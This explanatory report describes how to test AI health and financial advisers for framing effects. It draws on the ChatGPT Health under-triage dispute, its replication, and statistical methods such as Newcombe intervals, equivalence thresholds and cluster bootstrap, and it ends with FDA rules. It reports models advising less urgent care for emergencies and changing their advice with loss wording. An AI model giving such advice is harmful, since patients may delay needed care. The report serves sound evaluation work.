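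Testing the underlying model alone can give a different result from testing the deployed adviser. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition is and how soon it needs attention. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of urgency in 90.0% of cases, compared with 74% to 87% in the study's four main formats. This came from a single run, but it suggests that a few lines in a system prompt can affect the advice.

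The tester should run each prompt at least three times, at the randomness setting that users will get. A lower setting would make the answers look more repeatable than they are in practice. The tester should also count missing and unusable answers separately for each frame, because a product that refused to answer mainly when a message mentioned death would be treating the two frames differently. In FrameBench-HPS, 20,079 of the expected 20,160 answers were usable, and the loss is too small to matter much.

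### The ChatGPT Health dispute

The answer format a test requires can also change the result, as a dispute over ChatGPT Health shows. OpenAI launched this consumer health tool in January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it within days. They wrote 60 medical cases in 16 variants each and asked the tool to choose one of four urgency levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

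In 33 of the 64 answers about emergencies (52%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This is under-triage, meaning less urgent care than the patient needs. All 64 answers concerned just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the tool made no such errors in 128 answers.

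The prompt resembled an exam question. It required the tool to answer with a letter and a confidence score, even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test other prompts. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a publication for British family doctors.

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro and two colleagues published a partial replication that supported this objection. They tested five models on 17 new cases. The models were correct 70.1% of the time with patient-style messages and free answers, and 63.6% of the time in the exam format. In the asthma case, three models also did far better when they answered freely than when they chose a letter. However, the main comparison changed the message, the answer format and the system prompt together.

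A later version of the paper adds a fuller replication with six models and all 60 original cases. The replication separates the effect of the message from the effect of the answer format. The table shows how often the models chose an acceptable level of urgency, and how often they chose too low a level for the four emergency cases.

| Message | Answer | Acceptable, all cases | Under-triage, emergencies |
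|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with exam instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free answers to patient-style messages scored slightly worse than the exam format, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim that natural conversation generally improves performance. For emergencies, the under-triage rate on the same patient-style messages was 50% with free answers and 21% with letter answers.

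Much of that difference may come from the scoring. The free answers usually told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a test result was bad or a symptom returned. The four-level scale has no level for this advice, so the two language models that graded the answers often scored it as C. Some of the difference may come from the advice itself, because the models wrote new answers for each format.

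The replication tested other models, so it doesn't overturn the original result for ChatGPT Health. But it does show that the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often the tool gives dangerous advice in ordinary use. That figure depends on two conditions and one prompt, and the replication found that a different answer format can greatly raise or lower such a rate.

A framing test has the same problem, so a hospital should let the product answer as it normally does. Two graders should then sort the answers without knowing which frame each answer was responding to. The categories should include conditional advice, such as "have the operation if the scan is clear". In the replication, about 60% of free-form answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have.

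If language models do the grading, people need to check a sample. The two graders in the replication disagreed on 11.5% of the free answers to patient-style messages. Running the same questions again but requiring an answer of "yes", "no" or "uncertain" would show how much the result depends on the answer format. If a product asks questions before giving advice, the tester can prepare the patient's replies and use the same ones for both frames.

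### What to record

The test should report these measures for each kind of decision:

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Category changes | How often the advice differs between the frames |
| Direct reversals | How often the two answers plainly contradict each other |
| Direction of shift | Whether loss wording consistently makes the advice less favorable |
| Same-frame disagreement | How much change to expect by chance |
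| Agreement with experts, separately for each frame | Whether the advice is good and which wording makes it worse |

A framing gap alone can miss changes that cancel out. If loss wording turns 20 recommendations for treatment into recommendations against it, and does the reverse for another 20, the gap is zero even though 40 patients received different advice.

The experts should see both probabilities and give their own advice before reading the product's answers. For many decisions they should be able to accept more than one answer, including "it depends on what the patient wants". Agreement among experts doesn't settle every case. The three physicians who set the correct answers for the ChatGPT Health test agreed closely, but when another physician reviewed 15 disputed answers from the replication, that physician's own choice fell within the accepted range in only six.

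Consistent advice can still be unsafe. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that almost eliminating randomness made a model's answers more repeatable, but the model still under-triaged cases with warning signs.

An average error rate can also hide a higher rate in the most dangerous cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% of all questions about breathing problems but 22% of the high-risk ones. For ChatGPT-5.5, the figures were 4.7% and 8%. A hospital should therefore report results for high-risk decisions separately.

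### How to interpret a 10-point gap

Suppose the product recommends treatment in 108 of 120 answers (90%) under gain wording and 96 of 120 (80%) under loss wording. The framing gap is then 10 percentage points. Another 240 answers would probably give a slightly different gap, and a confidence interval shows how much it might vary.

Chandramouli and Gernand calculated their intervals with Newcombe's method, which starts with a separate 95% interval for each share. Using the Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages, these are 83.3% to 94.2% for the gain share and 72.0% to 86.2% for the loss share. If *p*₁ is the gain share with limits *l*₁ and *u*₁, and *p*₂ is the loss share with limits *l*₂ and *u*₂, the interval for the gap runs from

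(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √[(*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)²]

to

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + √[(*u*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *l*₂)²].

This gives a range of 0.9 to 19.1 points. If the answers are independent, there is good evidence of a gap, but its size could be anywhere from negligible to nearly 20 points.

With only 20 answers per frame, the same shares would give an interval from −13 to 33 points. That interval includes zero, so the tester would report no significant difference. But the data would also be compatible with a gap of 33 points, so the result wouldn't show that the advice is stable.

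To show stability, the tester first sets an equivalence threshold, the largest gap that would be acceptable. The product passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that threshold. Chandramouli and Gernand used a threshold of 10 points in either direction. They called a model "swayed" if its gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval was between −10 and 10 points, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

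| Treatment recommended, gain wording | Treatment recommended, loss wording | Gap | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 10 | −13 to 33 | Inconclusive |
| 108 of 120 | 96 of 120 | 10 | 1 to 19 | Swayed |
| 270 of 300 | 264 of 300 | 2 | −3 to 7 | Within threshold |

The threshold should depend on how much harm a changed recommendation could do. A 10-point gap means that wording changes the recommendation for at least 10 in every 100 patients, which may be tolerable for a choice between two similar creams but not for heart surgery. The threshold also affects how many gaps pass. Of the 24 main gaps in the reserve fund study, six were clearly within 15 points, two within 10 and none within 5. A hospital should therefore set its threshold before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose one because the product meets it.

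Passing such a test takes more answers than many testers would expect. Suppose wording has no effect and the product recommends treatment 85% of the time under both frames. With 120 independent answers per frame, it would meet a 10-point threshold only about one time in six, because chance alone usually pushes one end of the interval past 10 points. If *p* is the share recommending treatment and δ is the threshold, the number of answers per frame needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

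*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 1.28)² / δ².

With *p* = 0.85 and δ = 0.10, this gives about 270 answers per frame. A 5-point threshold would require four times as many.

### Why the number of scenarios matters

These calculations treat every answer as independent, but repeated answers to one question are usually alike. Suppose the 120 answers per frame came from 10 patients' questions, each run 12 times. The product might recommend treatment every time for nine patients under gain wording and for eight of the same nine under loss wording. The totals would again be 108 and 96, but the whole gap would come from one patient's question.

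The solution is to resample by question. A program draws 10 questions at random from the original 10, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question it draws, under both frames. It calculates the gap, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. About 35% of these samples would leave out the one question that produces the gap, and so would show no gap. The interval would run from 0 to 30 points instead of 1 to 19. This method is called a cluster bootstrap, and *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used it with 5,000 samples of its 240 scenarios.

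ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from 64 answers on four cases, with 15, 13, 5 and 0 errors out of 16 answers each. If the 64 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 40% to 63%. Resampling the four cases instead gives an interval of roughly 16% to 88%. Four cases are too few for any reliable interval, and running each of them 100 more times wouldn't help much.

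*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between estimating how well a model does on a fixed set of questions and estimating how well it would do on similar questions in general. The second estimate has a wider interval because it also accounts for which questions the testers happened to choose. A hospital needs the second estimate because future patients will ask new questions.

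A pilot test can show how many scenarios the full test needs. The tester calculates the gap for each scenario and then the standard deviation *s* of those gaps. To estimate the average gap to within *h* points, the test needs about (1.96 × *s* / *h*)² scenarios. If *s* is 30 points and *h* is 5, that is about 140 scenarios.

Testing 140 scenarios with two frames, three wordings of each frame, three probability levels and three runs would produce 7,560 answers. Experts would have to check 420 pairs of wordings, because the probability levels change only the numbers. Checking them will probably take most organizations more effort than running the model.

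### After an update and in live use

A deployed adviser should be tested again after any change to its model, prompts, guardrails or the way it retrieves documents, because each could affect how it responds to wording. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter of a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists these four kinds of change.

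The organization should run the reserved questions on the old and new versions, ideally on the same day, and calculate an interval for the change in the gap. Comparing each version separately with the threshold can be misleading, because if the old version was just inside it and the new one is just outside it, the difference may be due to chance.

Each test should also record the date, the settings and the exact model version. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their answers between January 9 and 11. OpenAI told Pulse that it continuously updates the model, so the results may not describe the tool a few months later. In the reserve fund study, the researchers recorded which dated version of an OpenAI model answered each request, because a model's general name can later refer to a different version.

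Live use is harder to test because each person usually asks a question in only one frame. Comparing patients who mention survival with those who mention death wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording, since people who mention death may be more worried or more seriously ill. A better method is to sample real requests, with suitable privacy protections, and reword each one in the opposite frame. The product answers both versions, but the patient sees only the answer to the original.

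Suppose a hospital checks 200 such pairs a month, and its earlier tests found that 7% of answers change by chance. If wording has no effect, it should expect about 14 category changes a month. Chance alone would produce 25 or more in less than 1% of months, so a count that high would justify a full test. Staff should also read some of the changed answers, because a single dangerous reversal may need action even when the total is normal.

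### What US medical-device rules say

Whether FDA rules apply depends on what the software does and who uses it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, explains when software that supports medical decisions is not a medical device. It must meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals, such as heart recordings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
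- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients doesn't meet the third condition, so it can't use this exemption. The FDA's other policies still apply to patient software that counts as a device, although the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for some products. The guidance is not legally binding.

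Framing is relevant to the fourth condition, although none of the four mentions balanced wording or framing tests. A doctor who sees only a death rate and a recommendation against surgery may not realize that the wording influenced the advice. Showing the survival rate as well would make the basis for the recommendation easier to review.

Makers of AI software that is a medical device can ask FDA to approve a plan for future changes. They can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan could include a framing test among the checks the maker agrees to run before each update.

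The FDA is still considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the type of AI behind chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions on subjects such as risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterward. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it creates no new testing requirements. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

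That approach would make testing during live use more important. In September 2025, the FDA had already requested comments on how to detect and respond to changes in how AI devices perform in practice. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that this request didn't set new expectations either. These documents concern medical devices, so a financial firm can use the same test procedure but has to follow its own regulator's rules on how to present risk.
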